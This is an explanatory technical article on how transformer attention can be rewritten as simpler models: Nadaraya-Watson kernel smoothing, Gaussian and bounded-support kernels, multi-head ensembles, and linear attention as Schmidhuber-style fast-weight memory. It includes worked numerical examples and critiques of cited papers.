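# Attention as Kernel Smoothing and Other Reformulations of Transformers as Simpler Models

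## What a transformer computes and what a simpler reformulation claims

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a passage of text, by repeatedly mixing information between its positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and large language models now use versions of it. Researchers have since rewritten parts of the transformer as older and simpler models, including a kind of weighted average from the 1960s. Each reformulation is a claim that some part of a transformer equals a simpler known model, can act as one, or moves towards one during training. Statisticians know a good deal about how the simpler models behave and when they fail, but nobody yet knows as much about large trained transformers.

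### One token through one layer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word in "The river burst its bank" is one token, the model looks up "bank" in a table and replaces it with a vector called its embedding. The embedding is a list of 512 numbers in the original transformer and 12,288 in GPT-3 (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to mark the token's position, because their network had no other way to represent word order.

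So far the vector for "bank" would be the same in a sentence about money. Context comes in through attention. An attention head multiplies each token's vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

The query $q_i$ encodes what the token looks for, the key $k_i$ is what other tokens' queries match it by, and the value $v_i$ is what it passes on. To update "bank", the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token up to and including "bank" itself. It turns these scores into weights and averages the values:

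$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}.$$

This is softmax attention. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the denominator makes the weights sum to one. The sums stop at position $i$ because a model trained to predict the next token must not have access to it in advance. Each query and key vector has $d_k$ entries. Dot products tend to be larger when the vectors have more entries, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would make the softmax's gradients too small to learn from, so they divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

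Suppose three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An example in the online textbook chapter *Queries, Keys, and Values* uses the values (1, 3), (0, 0) and (4, 1), and with these the output is about (1.0, 2.1). If the scores are multiplied by ten, the first token gets 99.995% of the weight. The same formula can average over many tokens or put nearly all the weight on one, depending on the scale of the scores.

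A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer has eight heads per layer, and GPT-3 has 96 in each of its 96 layers. Vaswani and colleagues joined the heads' outputs end to end and multiplied the result by one more matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that this equals giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results, so the heads within a layer contribute independently.

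After attention comes the MLP, a small feed-forward network that acts on each position separately. In the 2017 design it expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the rest back to 512. Neither attention nor the MLP overwrites the token's vector; each adds its output to what was there. In the arrangement that modern models use, a layer turns $x$ into $y$ in two steps:

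$$h = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad y = h + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)),$$

where Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. According to the textbook chapter *The Transformer Block*, attention is the only place where positions interact, yet roughly two-thirds of the parameters in a standard layer sit in the MLP.

The vector $y$ then enters the next layer, which repeats the procedure with different matrices. The last layer outputs the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added to it, and a final matrix and softmax convert this sum into a probability for each possible next token. From the second layer on, heads compare vectors that earlier layers have already mixed across positions, so a key at the position of "river" may carry information about the whole phrase. This complicates any simpler description that treats keys and values as raw data.

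### Attention without the softmax

Much of the theory behind the reformulations concerns a simpler operation, linear attention. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, reached it by treating softmax attention as one case of a general formula, in which any non-negative similarity function can supply the weights. Softmax attention uses $\exp(q \cdot k/\sqrt{d_k})$. Linear attention uses a plain dot product $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is some fixed transformation of the vectors:

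$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} \big(\phi(q_i) \cdot \phi(k_j)\big)\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le i} \phi(q_i) \cdot \phi(k_j)} = \frac{\Big(\sum_{j \le i} v_j\, \phi(k_j)^\top\Big)\, \phi(q_i)}{\Big(\sum_{j \le i} \phi(k_j)\Big) \cdot \phi(q_i)}.$$

The second form only regroups the terms of the first, but the large bracket in its numerator is now a matrix that does not depend on the query. The model can therefore build this matrix up one token at a time, and the amount of computation for each new token stays constant however long the text grows.

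Theorists often also drop the denominator and leave the vectors untransformed, which gives $o_i = \sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j$. With weights of 2, 1 and 0, the three values above now produce (2, 6), which is no longer an average of them. Doubling the query doubles the output of this simplified linear attention, whereas in softmax attention it concentrates the weight on the best-matching keys. A suitable $\phi$ would in principle reproduce the softmax exactly, but as Katharopoulos and colleagues noted, that $\phi$ has infinitely many dimensions. Applying a theorem about linear attention to softmax attention therefore requires a further argument.

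### Learning from a prompt and learning by gradient descent

Brown and colleagues set GPT-3 tasks by writing a few solved examples into its prompt, such as English sentences with their French translations, and then an unsolved one. On many tasks its answers improved as the examples increased, although its stored weights never changed. This is in-context learning. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) puts it in symbols. If the prompt holds $n$ solved examples, each an input $x_i$ followed by its answer $y_i$, and ends with an unsolved input $x_{n+1}$, the model draws its answer from

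$$\hat{y}_{n+1} \sim P_{\mathrm{LM}}(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_n, y_n, x_{n+1}).$$

Fine-tuning, by contrast, uses the examples to train the stored weights further. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists interpretations of in-context learning as Bayesian inference, gradient descent, linear regression and meta-learning (learning how to learn).

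Linear regression is the usual test case because its right answer is known. Least squares, which Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, trace to Legendre and Gauss, fits a linear rule to example pairs by choosing the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise the total squared error

$$L(\beta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - x_i^\top \beta)^2.$$

Gradient descent approaches the minimum by small steps. At each one it computes the gradient $\nabla L$, the direction in which the error rises fastest, and moves the other way:

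$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\beta_t) = \beta_t + 2\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - x_i^\top \beta_t)\, x_i.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Each example moves $\beta$ along its input $x_i$, in proportion to the remaining error on that example.

Developers train transformers with variants of gradient descent, adjusting billions of parameters to reduce the error in predicting the next token. This training is separate from the reformulation, which proposes that the trained network itself runs something like gradient descent on the examples in its prompt.

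Distribution shift is a difference between the kind of data a model was trained on and the kind it is tested on. Testing under such a shift helps distinguish methods that agree on familiar data. For example, a network that has learned a rough shortcut for typical regression problems may match least squares closely on those problems but give inaccurate predictions when the inputs are ten times larger, whereas least squares would be unaffected.

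### Known operations, unexplained numbers

The operations above are all known. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives essentially complete pseudocode in about 50 lines. Researchers can also record every weight and intermediate result. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory is hard to build because neural networks are complex, not because their workings are hidden.

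The pseudocode specifies a multiplication by $W_Q$, but training sets the entries of $W_Q$, and the model's behaviour depends on them. GPT-3 has 175 billion learned numbers. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion, and its model card lists 93 layers. Nobody assigned these numbers a meaning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result.

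Reading the numbers one by one does not help much. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a reason in his notebook page *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023). If $R$ is any rotation, then

$$(R W_Q x) \cdot (R W_K x') = (W_Q x) \cdot (W_K x'),$$

so infinitely many pairs of matrices yield exactly the same attention weights, and a single entry means little by itself. Larger units have problems too. Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence that individual heads respond to several unrelated things. Even a head's attention weights can mislead: in the numerical example, the second token received 24% of the weight although its value was zero.

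A transformer may also learn a method that no person would think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect.

### Four reformulations and four strengths of claim

A reformulation is an attempt to get around this difficulty by describing part of the network as a model that people already understand. Softmax attention is algebraically a kernel smoother, which predicts by averaging known outputs, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new input. Attention without softmax is a fast-weight memory, a matrix that the network updates at every token. Researchers have proved that training drives attention towards a support vector machine, a method that separates two groups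 of points with the widest possible gap. A transformer can also carry out gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, and Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) went further in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, describing in-context learning in language models as implicit fine-tuning.

These statements need very different kinds of support. The first kind is an exact identity, which holds for any weights. One example is Elhage and colleagues' rewriting of joined heads as a sum. Algebra alone can prove it, and it remains true in a model of any size that uses the same operation. But an identity also holds for a network with random weights, so it cannot by itself explain what training achieved.

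A construction is weaker. It shows that some weights would make a transformer behave like the simpler model, usually because a researcher has written down the matrices by hand. This establishes what the architecture can compute, but not whether a trained model computes it. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the hypothesis that some weights simulate gradient descent on a given task from the hypothesis that any weights produced by ordinary pretraining do so on every well-defined task.

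Theorems about training partly close the gap. Each theorem assumes a simplified network, a kind of data and a training rule, and establishes which weights training approaches. Simon and colleagues compare such solvable settings to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which give physicists intuition about more complex systems. The result is not guaranteed to hold when the assumptions fail, and it may describe a limit that real training runs never get close to.

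The remaining kind of support is a measured match, in which researchers compare the outputs, internal states or responses to altered inputs of a trained model and the simpler one. Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with explicit fine-tuning on real tasks and reported similar behaviour from several perspectives. Such a match is evidence about actual trained weights, but only for the models and inputs tested, and two different methods can give the same answers on those inputs.

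Whatever kind of support a reformulation has, it matters which part of the network it covers. An account of one attention head leaves out the MLPs, which contain most of the parameters, and the interactions among dozens of layers.

The assumptions behind a reformulation also need scrutiny. For instance, Yao and colleagues prove that two ways of adapting a model to its context are both equivalent to kernel ridge regression, a relative of least squares. Their proof assumes squared error, a linear output stage and fixed features, but a language model learns its features during training.

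The claim may also not hold for transformers trained in the ordinary way. Shen and colleagues object that several influential experiments trained transformers directly on sequences of example pairs from one narrow family of tasks, such as linear regression, whereas language models learn from natural text. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) likewise warns that findings on toy models may not apply to large networks.

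The hardest test of a reformulation is whether it predicts anything researchers did not already know. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. By that standard, a new name for a familiar formula adds little understanding. A reformulation is more useful if it predicts, for example, how a model's answer will change when someone reverses the order of the examples in its prompt, because an experiment can then prove it wrong.

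## Softmax attention is algebraically a kernel smoother

Suppose someone has recorded an output $y_j$ at each of $n$ inputs $x_j$ and wants to predict the output at a new input $x$. The crudest method copies the output of the most similar known input. Averaging over the ten nearest uses more of the data, but the tenth-nearest point then counts as much as the nearest. In 1964 E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed an average over all the points, with weights that depend on similarity:

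$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{K(x, x_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} K(x, x_l)}\, y_j.$$

The kernel $K$ is a nonnegative function that measures how similar two inputs are. Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one. Statisticians call this method a kernel smoother, or the Nadaraya-Watson estimator.

Softmax attention has the same form. Put the query $q_i$ in place of the new input, the keys in place of the known inputs and the values in place of the known outputs, and choose the kernel $K(q, k) = \exp(q \cdot k/\sqrt{d_k})$. The estimator becomes

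$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}\, v_j,$$

which is the attention formula, term by term. The match involves no approximation and holds for any weight matrices, trained or random.

The same output is also the solution to a regression problem. It is the constant vector $c$ that minimises $\sum_j K(q_i, k_j)\,\|v_j - c\|^2$, because setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_j K(q_i, k_j)(v_j - c) = 0$. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) builds on this and describes an attention layer as fitting a new regression for every query, with a constant as the fitted function.

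Machine-learning researchers also use "kernel regression" for a different method, a relative of least squares. Wang and colleagues show that this method multiplies the similarities by the inverse of a matrix that records how similar the keys are to one another. This corrects for redundancy among the keys. Attention has no such correction, so a key and value that occur twice in a context get twice the weight.

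### An old method under a new name

*Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) seems to be the first published statement of the identity. It defines attention as a kernel smoother with three parts: a non-negative kernel, a function that produces the values, and a filter that determines which keys are available to each query. The filter can enforce the rule that a token may not use later tokens.

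Shalizi credits Tsai and colleagues with the identity, though heworked it out himself in March 2023 before finding their paper. He had read *Attention Is All You Need* several times and could follow the mathematics, but he could not see what attention was supposed to be doing. He concluded that neural-network researchers had reinvented the 1964 estimator and, around 2015, given it a misleading name. Human attention is selective, whereas softmax attention gives some weight to every available vector.

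Shalizi also concedes that a large and able group of researchers worked on kernel methods in machine learning for years without getting anything like the results of modern language models. He contrasts "It's just kernel smoothing" with "You can do that with just kernel smoothing!?!" and finds the second reaction humbling. The earlier researchers' experience also limits what the algebraic identity can explain. Part of the gap in results may be due to scale, since nobody trained the older methods on comparable amounts of text. The rest presumably comes from what transformers add to the smoother.

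### When the kernel is Gaussian

Textbook smoothers usually measure similarity by distance. The standard choice is the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|q - k\|^2/2h^2)$, in which the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly a point's weight falls as it gets further away. Attention uses a dot product instead. To compare the two, expand the squared distance,

$$\|q - k_j\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|k_j\|^2 - 2\, q \cdot k_j,$$

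and substitute it into the Gaussian:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|q-k_j\|^2}{2h^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|q\|^2}{2h^2}\right) \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|k_j\|^2}{2h^2}\right) \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{h^2}\right).$$

The first factor is the same for every key, so it cancels when the weights are divided by their total. The second factor also cancels, but only if all the keys have the same norm (length). The third factor is attention's kernel if $h^2 = \sqrt{d_k}$. Softmax attention is therefore a Gaussian smoother with squared bandwidth $\sqrt{d_k}$ when the key norms are equal.

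Published bandwidths differ. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, get $h^2 = \sqrt{d_k}$, which agrees with the derivation. Wang and colleagues give $2\sqrt{d_k}$, but this is the whole denominator of the exponent, so their kernel is the same. Fokoué (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation*, mistakenly gives $h = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$ and infers that larger heads have sharper kernels. For a given query and keys, a larger $d_k$ shrinks the scores and flattens the weights. When $d_k = 64$, the correct bandwidth is about 2.8, but Fokoué's formula gives 0.125.

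A one-dimensional example shows the effect of unequal norms. The scale is 1, so $h = 1$. The query is 1, and the two tokens have values 10 and 20.

| Keys | Attention weights | Attention output | Gaussian weights | Gaussian output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.881 and 0.119 | 11.2 | 0.881 and 0.119 | 11.2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.119 and 0.881 | 18.8 | 0.881 and 0.119 | 11.2 |

In the second row, the first key equals the query, but attention puts most of the weight on the other key because it has a larger norm. Shalizi requires a kernel to be largest when its two inputs are equal. The exponential dot product, which he gives as an example, does not meet this requirement unless the norms are fixed.

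Some models do fix them, at least roughly, through query-key normalisation, which rescales every query and key to a standard size. Developers introduced it because it stabilises the training of large models. Wang and colleagues observe that it is also the condition under which attention becomes a proper distance-based smoother. The Qwen-3 architecture includes it, and *Parallax* (Zuo, Pai and colleagues, 2026) builds on that architecture.

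The length to which queries and keys are normalised limits how unevenly a head can weight the keys. If queries and keys have length 1 and 64 entries, scaled scores range only from −1/8 to 1/8, so the best-matching key can get at most 1.28 times the weight of the worst, and the head would compute a nearly uniform average. Qwen-3 normalises the root mean square of the entries to 1, which gives a length of 8 and allows the ratio to reach about nine million. This normalisation usually also multiplies each entry by a learned factor, so key norms can again differ somewhat.

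The query's norm cancels in the derivation but still affects the attention weights. Doubling a query doubles its scores, which is equivalent to halving the squared bandwidth around the original query if all keys have the same norm. A transformer can therefore set a separate bandwidth for each token through the query's norm, with a larger norm giving a narrower bandwidth.

When key norms vary, attention weights equal Gaussian weights times a factor of $\exp(\|k_j\|^2/2\sqrt{d_k})$, which is larger for longer keys. *Local Linear Attention* (Zuo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this factor can serve as a position encoding. The idea is coherent because a common position encoding can be written in the same form. That encoding subtracts $m(i - j)$ from the score between positions $i$ and $j$, so that distant tokens count less. The $mi$ part is the same for every key and cancels in the softmax,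 which leaves a bonus $mj$ that depends only on the key's position. Squared key norms would have the same effect if they grew linearly with position, but nothing in the formula makes them grow that way.

### Where attention departs from textbook smoothing

A textbook kernel is symmetric, and the analyst picks it in advance. In terms of the token vectors, attention's kernel is $\exp(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K x'/\sqrt{d_k})$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned in training. Because the two matrices differ, "bank" can score higher against "river" than "river" does against "bank". *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) presents a theorem that dot-product attention can learn any asymmetric indefinite kernel, a class that includes similarities without the usual symmetry or positivity properties. Calling a head a kernel smoother therefore rules out very little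 about how it will behave.

Tsai and colleagues tested how much the form of the kernel matters. They trained small models to translate German into English, scored by BLEU (higher is better), and to predict Wikipedia text, scored by perplexity (lower is better).

| Kernel on content | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, as in standard attention | 33.98 | 24.10 |
| Exponential with $W_Q = W_K$ | 33.78 | 24.01 |
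| Gaussian | 34.26 | 24.13 |
| Squared dot product | 32.72 | 25.91 |
| Plain dot product | did not converge | did not converge |

Making the kernel symmetric barely hurt performance, and the Gaussian kernel did about as well as the standard one, so neither the asymmetry nor the bonus for long keys seems to have been essential in these models. The plain dot product failed, and Tsai and colleagues think this is because it can be negative. They kept the best of five training runs for each setting, and the smallest gaps in the table could easily be noise. The comparison shows only that training can work with either formula, not whether the standard models had learned keys of equal norm.

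A deeper difference is that an attention head has no underlying function to estimate. In ordinary regression, the pairs $(x_j, y_j)$ are observed, and the estimator approximates a function $f$ with $y_j = f(x_j) + \text{noise}$. In an attention head, the keys and values are both linear projections of the same token vectors, and training adjusts both projections to improve next-token prediction. There is no true value at $q_i$ to check the output against.

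If we treat attention literally as a regression of values on keys, a square, invertible $W_K$ would make every value exactly $W_V W_K^{-1} k_j$. A linear fit would then be perfect, and a smoother would be the wrong tool. Real heads avoid this problem because $W_K$ projects the token vector to a much smaller key, from 12,288 dimensions to 128 in GPT-3.

A textbook smoother uses the same data set for every prediction, but under causal masking, the token at position 5 has five data points and the token at position 5,000 has 5,000. Tsai and colleagues proved that masked attention is sensitive to order even without position encoding, since reordering the tokens changes which keys each query can attend to. In their translation model, removing position encoding from the masked attention lowered BLEU only from 34.71 to 34.49. In text prediction, though, the mask was a poor substitute for position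 encoding, and the same change raised perplexity from 24.28 to 30.92.

Position encoding enters through the kernel. The original transformer adds a position vector to each token's vector, so a single kernel compares content and position together. Tsai and colleagues argued for multiplying two kernels, one for each. Their version reached a perplexity of 24.28, against 30.97 for the original scheme. This only slightly supports the kernel view as a guide to design, because Transformer-XL already used a product of this kind and scored 24.10.

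The mask also lets each token attend to itself, which adds a term that the 1964 formula lacks. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, had to remove this term. They took a single attention layer with random, untrained weights and placed a series of artificial token vectors, called a soft prompt, before the query. They solved linear equations to choose these vectors so that each one's score matched the exponent of a Gaussian kernel. They then raised all the prompt's scores by a constant until the query's weight on itself became negligible. With a suitable prompt, the layer could approximate any function in a broad smoothness class. The prompt contained all the information about the function, so a layer can act as a Gaussian smoother without any training.

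Finally, a head's output does not determine the geometry of its kernel, because many pairs of matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ give the same attention weights. For any invertible matrix $A$, not only a rotation, replacing each key $k$ by $Ak$ and each query $q$ by $A^{-\top} q$ preserves every dot product but can change norms and distances. Adding the same vector to every key also leaves the attention weights unchanged, because it multiplies all of a query's unnormalized weights by a common factor, which cancels in the normalization.

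Subtracting 2 from the keys 1 and 3 in the example above changes them to −1 and 1. The attention weights stay at 0.119 and 0.881, and the Gaussian weights now match them. So whether a head counts as a Gaussian smoother can depend on a choice of coordinates that doesn't affect what the head does. Query-key normalisation removes most of the freedom to choose coordinates, since few transformations preserve the length of every vector.

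Shalizi argues that even the product of the separate matrices, $W = W_Q^\top W_K$, is not uniquely determined, because training also sets the token vectors. Replacing every token vector $x$ with $rx$, where $r$ is an invertible matrix, and $W$ with $r^{-\top} W r^{-1}$ leaves all the scores unchanged. He calls this bad news for interpreting the parameters but good news for finding ones that perform well.

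### Bias, variance and fitting a line

Statisticians have studied kernel smoothers for sixty years, and some of their results carry over to attention. The best known concerns bandwidth. A narrow kernel averages only a few points, so noise in individual outputs affects the estimate (variance). A wide kernel also averages in distant points whose outputs are systematically different, which causes bias. The bandwidth that best balances these errors depends on how much data there is, but standard attention divides its scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ regardless of context length. Santos and colleagues cite several recent designs that adjust the scale to that length.

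Smoothers also make a characteristic error at the edge of the data. Suppose the true relation is $f(x) = 10x$ and the data are inputs 1, 2 and 3 with outputs 10, 20 and 30. At $x = 2$ a Gaussian smoother with $h = 1$ returns 20, because the errors on the two sides cancel. At $x = 1$ all the other points lie on one side, and it returns about 15 instead of 10. The remedy is to fit a line near the query instead of a constant:

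$$\min_{b,\,W} \sum_{j} K(q, k_j)\, \big\|v_j - b - W(k_j - q)\big\|^2,$$

with $b$ as the prediction at $q$. On these data the local line recovers 10 exactly.

Zuo and colleagues argued in 2025 that queries near the edge are common in language models, because keys have many dimensions and no token can attend to later ones. They compared the errors of a single global line, a local constant (the analogue of softmax attention) and a local line as the number $n$ of key-value pairs grows. When the true function is not linear, the global line has an error that more data cannot remove. If the function is also steep near the edge, the squared error of the local constant shrinks no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, while that of the local line shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-4/(d+4)}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the keys.

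The ranking is informative, but we can infer little about real heads from the rates. With $d = 128$, as in GPT-3, even the better rate is $n^{-1/33}$, so halving the error would take $2^{33}$ (more than eight billion) times as many tokens in the context. If smoothing works well in such a head, the relevant keys must vary along far fewer than 128 directions. Hsu and Lai make this kind of assumption, and their rates depend on the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. The proofs by Zuo and colleagues also assume that data points are independent, but the tokens of a text are not.

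Fitting local lines has some experimental support. Wang and colleagues compared attention-like layers with no learned parameters at predicting the next step in a synthetic sequence of 256 keys, whose dynamics changed abruptly a quarter of the way through. The local-linear version adapted better than softmax attention, both in the fast-changing first part and after the switch.

For language models, fitting the exact local line takes a lot of computation, because each query requires solving its own system of equations. In 2026 Zuo and colleagues replaced this step with a learned projection and trained language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. At the larger size, perplexity on WikiText fell from 18.11 with softmax attention to 17.08. At the smaller size, the gain remained after controlling for extra parameters and for extra computation in attention. But these models were trained with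 the Muon optimiser, and with the more common AdamW the advantage shrank or disappeared.

This is only indirect evidence for the statistical argument. When a learned vector replaces the regression solution, the layer no longer fits a local line, so the theorem about edge bias no longer applies. The statistical argument led to a useful extra term, but it may not explain why the term helps.

### Sparse attention as kernels with bounded support

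A Gaussian kernel never reaches zero, so softmax attention gives some weight to every token. In a long context these small weights add up. If one key's score is 5 higher than the others, which are all equal, that key gets 60% of the weight in a context of 100 tokens but only 1.5% in a context of 10,000. Researchers have therefore designed sparse forms of attention, in which most weights are exactly zero.

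Santos and colleagues showed that several of these correspond to kernels with bounded support, which statisticians have long used and which drop to zero beyond a certain distance. The simplest is the Epanechnikov kernel, $1 - \|k - q\|^2/h^2$, with negative results set to zero. For queries and keys of length 1,

$$1 - \frac{\|k - q\|^2}{h^2} = \frac{2}{h^2}\left(k \cdot q - \Big(1 - \frac{h^2}{2}\Big)\right),$$

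so a key counts only if its dot product with the query exceeds a threshold. Dividing by the total gives a known method, normalised ReLU attention. Its weakness is easy to read off the kernel: if no key lies within the bandwidth, every weight is zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

Sparsemax avoids this by choosing the threshold for each query so that the weights sum to one, which in kernel terms means widening the bandwidth until it includes enough keys. Raising the bracket to a power $r$ produces a family of kernels. Powers 2 and 3 give the biweight and triweight kernels, which match a sparse method called $\alpha$-entmax with $\alpha = 1 + 1/r$. As $r$ goes to infinity, the family approaches softmax, whose kernel is the Gaussian.

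Santos and colleagues tested these kernels in Memory Mosaics, a transformer-like design that is a kernel smoother by construction because its queries and keys are the same. On simple children's stories, the kernels with adaptive bandwidth had lower error than the Gaussian in models with one and eight layers, but the difference nearly disappeared with 12 layers. The adaptive kernels helped more on a recall task with sequences longer than those in training. At 64 times the training length, accuracy was 25% with the triweight kernel and 5% with a Gaussian restricted to the 32 nearest keys. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and none was a standard transformer.

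The correspondence is more than a change of name, because it organises methods that researchers invented independently and explains why normalised ReLU fails.

### Many heads as an ensemble

If one head is a smoother, a layer of heads is a set of smoothers with different kernels, and the layer combines their outputs linearly. Shalizi leaves open why this helps. The heads might act as an ensemble that compensates for a badly chosen kernel, or developers may just be hoping that one of the kernels is useful.

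Fokoué develops the ensemble reading. Suppose $H$ heads all estimate the same quantity and the layer averages them. The expected squared error is then

$$\Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_h B_h\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{H^2}\sum_h V_h + \frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{h \ne h'} C_{hh'},$$

where $B_h$ is the bias of head $h$, $V_h$ its variance and $C_{hh'}$ the covariance between two heads. Take two unbiased heads with variance 1 each. If they always agree, averaging them leaves the error at 1. If their errors are uncorrelated, it falls to 0.5. Adding heads therefore helps only so far as they make different errors.

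This decomposition is standard and correct, but the conclusions Fokoué draws from it are less well supported. Fokoué claims that heads do best when their key matrices are orthogonal, and that this explains why trained heads specialise in different linguistic patterns. The argument minimises an upper bound on the error, not the error itself. It also treats the covariance as zero for orthogonal matrices, although two heads that average the same noisy values share some of that noise whatever their weights. The recommended trade-off between the number of heads and their size rests on the mistaken bandwidth.

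The assumption that all heads share a target is the hardest to accept. Heads have separate value matrices and add their outputs to the token's vector in different directions. If one head tracks syntax and another links pronouns to names, they estimate different quantities, so averaging out their errors cannot be the main reason for having both.

### What the identity leaves out

The Nadaraya-Watson formula describes one attention head and leaves out the feed-forward networks (MLPs). In Shalizi's sketch of a transformer, the repeating unit is a kernel smoother followed by a narrow, shallow feed-forward network. Older kernel methods had the smoother but not the feed-forward network.

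The single-head identity also does not account for depth. Statistical theory for smoothers takes the data as given, but from the second layer on, a head smooths the outputs of earlier layers. Fokoué lists the composition of layers as an open problem. The identity therefore does not show whether a complete model's answers resemble kernel regression on the examples in its prompt. Researchers have examined that question empirically in the language model GPT-J.

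The formula does not specify what the similarity function measures. A head that always copies from the previous word and a head that finds the name a pronoun refers to are both kernel smoothers with the same equation.

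## Attention without softmax is a fast-weight memory

A kernel smoother has to keep all its data, because every prediction compares the new input with each stored one. Around 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber was working on networks that stored information about past inputs in their weights, which changed while the network was running, so they didn't need to keep a list of the inputs.

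Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, described a system of two networks. Gradient descent gradually adjusts the ordinary weights of the slow network. At every time step, the slow network's outputs change the weights of the fast network, possibly by a large amount, and the fast network produces the answer. In one experiment, the system had to remember where a car was parked. The slow network received a signal for one of three parking slots, for a single time step, along with random distracting inputs. Later, the fast network received the input "where is my car?" and had to output the slot. Within 6,000 time steps, the slow network learned to store the car's location by strengthening the fast weight between the question and the right slot.

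To control every fast weight separately, the slow network needs one output per weight, or 4,096 outputs for a fast network with 64 inputs and 64 outputs. Schmidhuber's alternative would need only 128, one for each input unit and one for each output unit of the fast network. Each weight changes by the product of the slow network's outputs for the two units it connects. These products form the outer product $v k^\top$, where $k$ holds the values for the input units and $v$ those for the output units. On the task of remembering which of two events came last, this version took 800 time steps to learn, compared with 300 for the version with separate outputs.

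*Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, Schmidhuber's 1992 journal paper, presents fast-weight systems as an alternative to recurrent networks, which carry information forward in the activity of their units. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, trace the idea of quickly changing weights to Christoph von der Malsburg in 1981 and to Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut in 1987, but those proposals included no method for learning how the fast weights should change.

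### The same sum in a different order

Simplified linear attention weights each value by a plain dot product of query and key. A dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ can also be written $k_j^\top q_i$, and the query can then move outside the sum:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j = \sum_{j \le i} v_j\, k_j^\top q_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} v_j k_j^\top\Big) q_i = S_i\, q_i.$$

The matrix $S_i$ contains no query, and each token changes it by one outer product:

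$$S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top, \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

If the key is $(0, 1, 0)$, the outer product is a matrix with $v$ as its second column and zeros elsewhere. The key determines which column stores the value, and multiplying the matrix by a query equal to the key returns that column. Most keys have several nonzero entries, so they spread the value over several columns.

Linear attention is a fast-weight system. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the slow weights, which stay fixed after training, and $S$ is the fast network. Schmidhuber's 1991 system differed in two details. It squashed every fast weight into the range from 0 to 1, and its fast network produced its output before the update, whereas in linear attention the output for a token can also include what that token just added to $S$.

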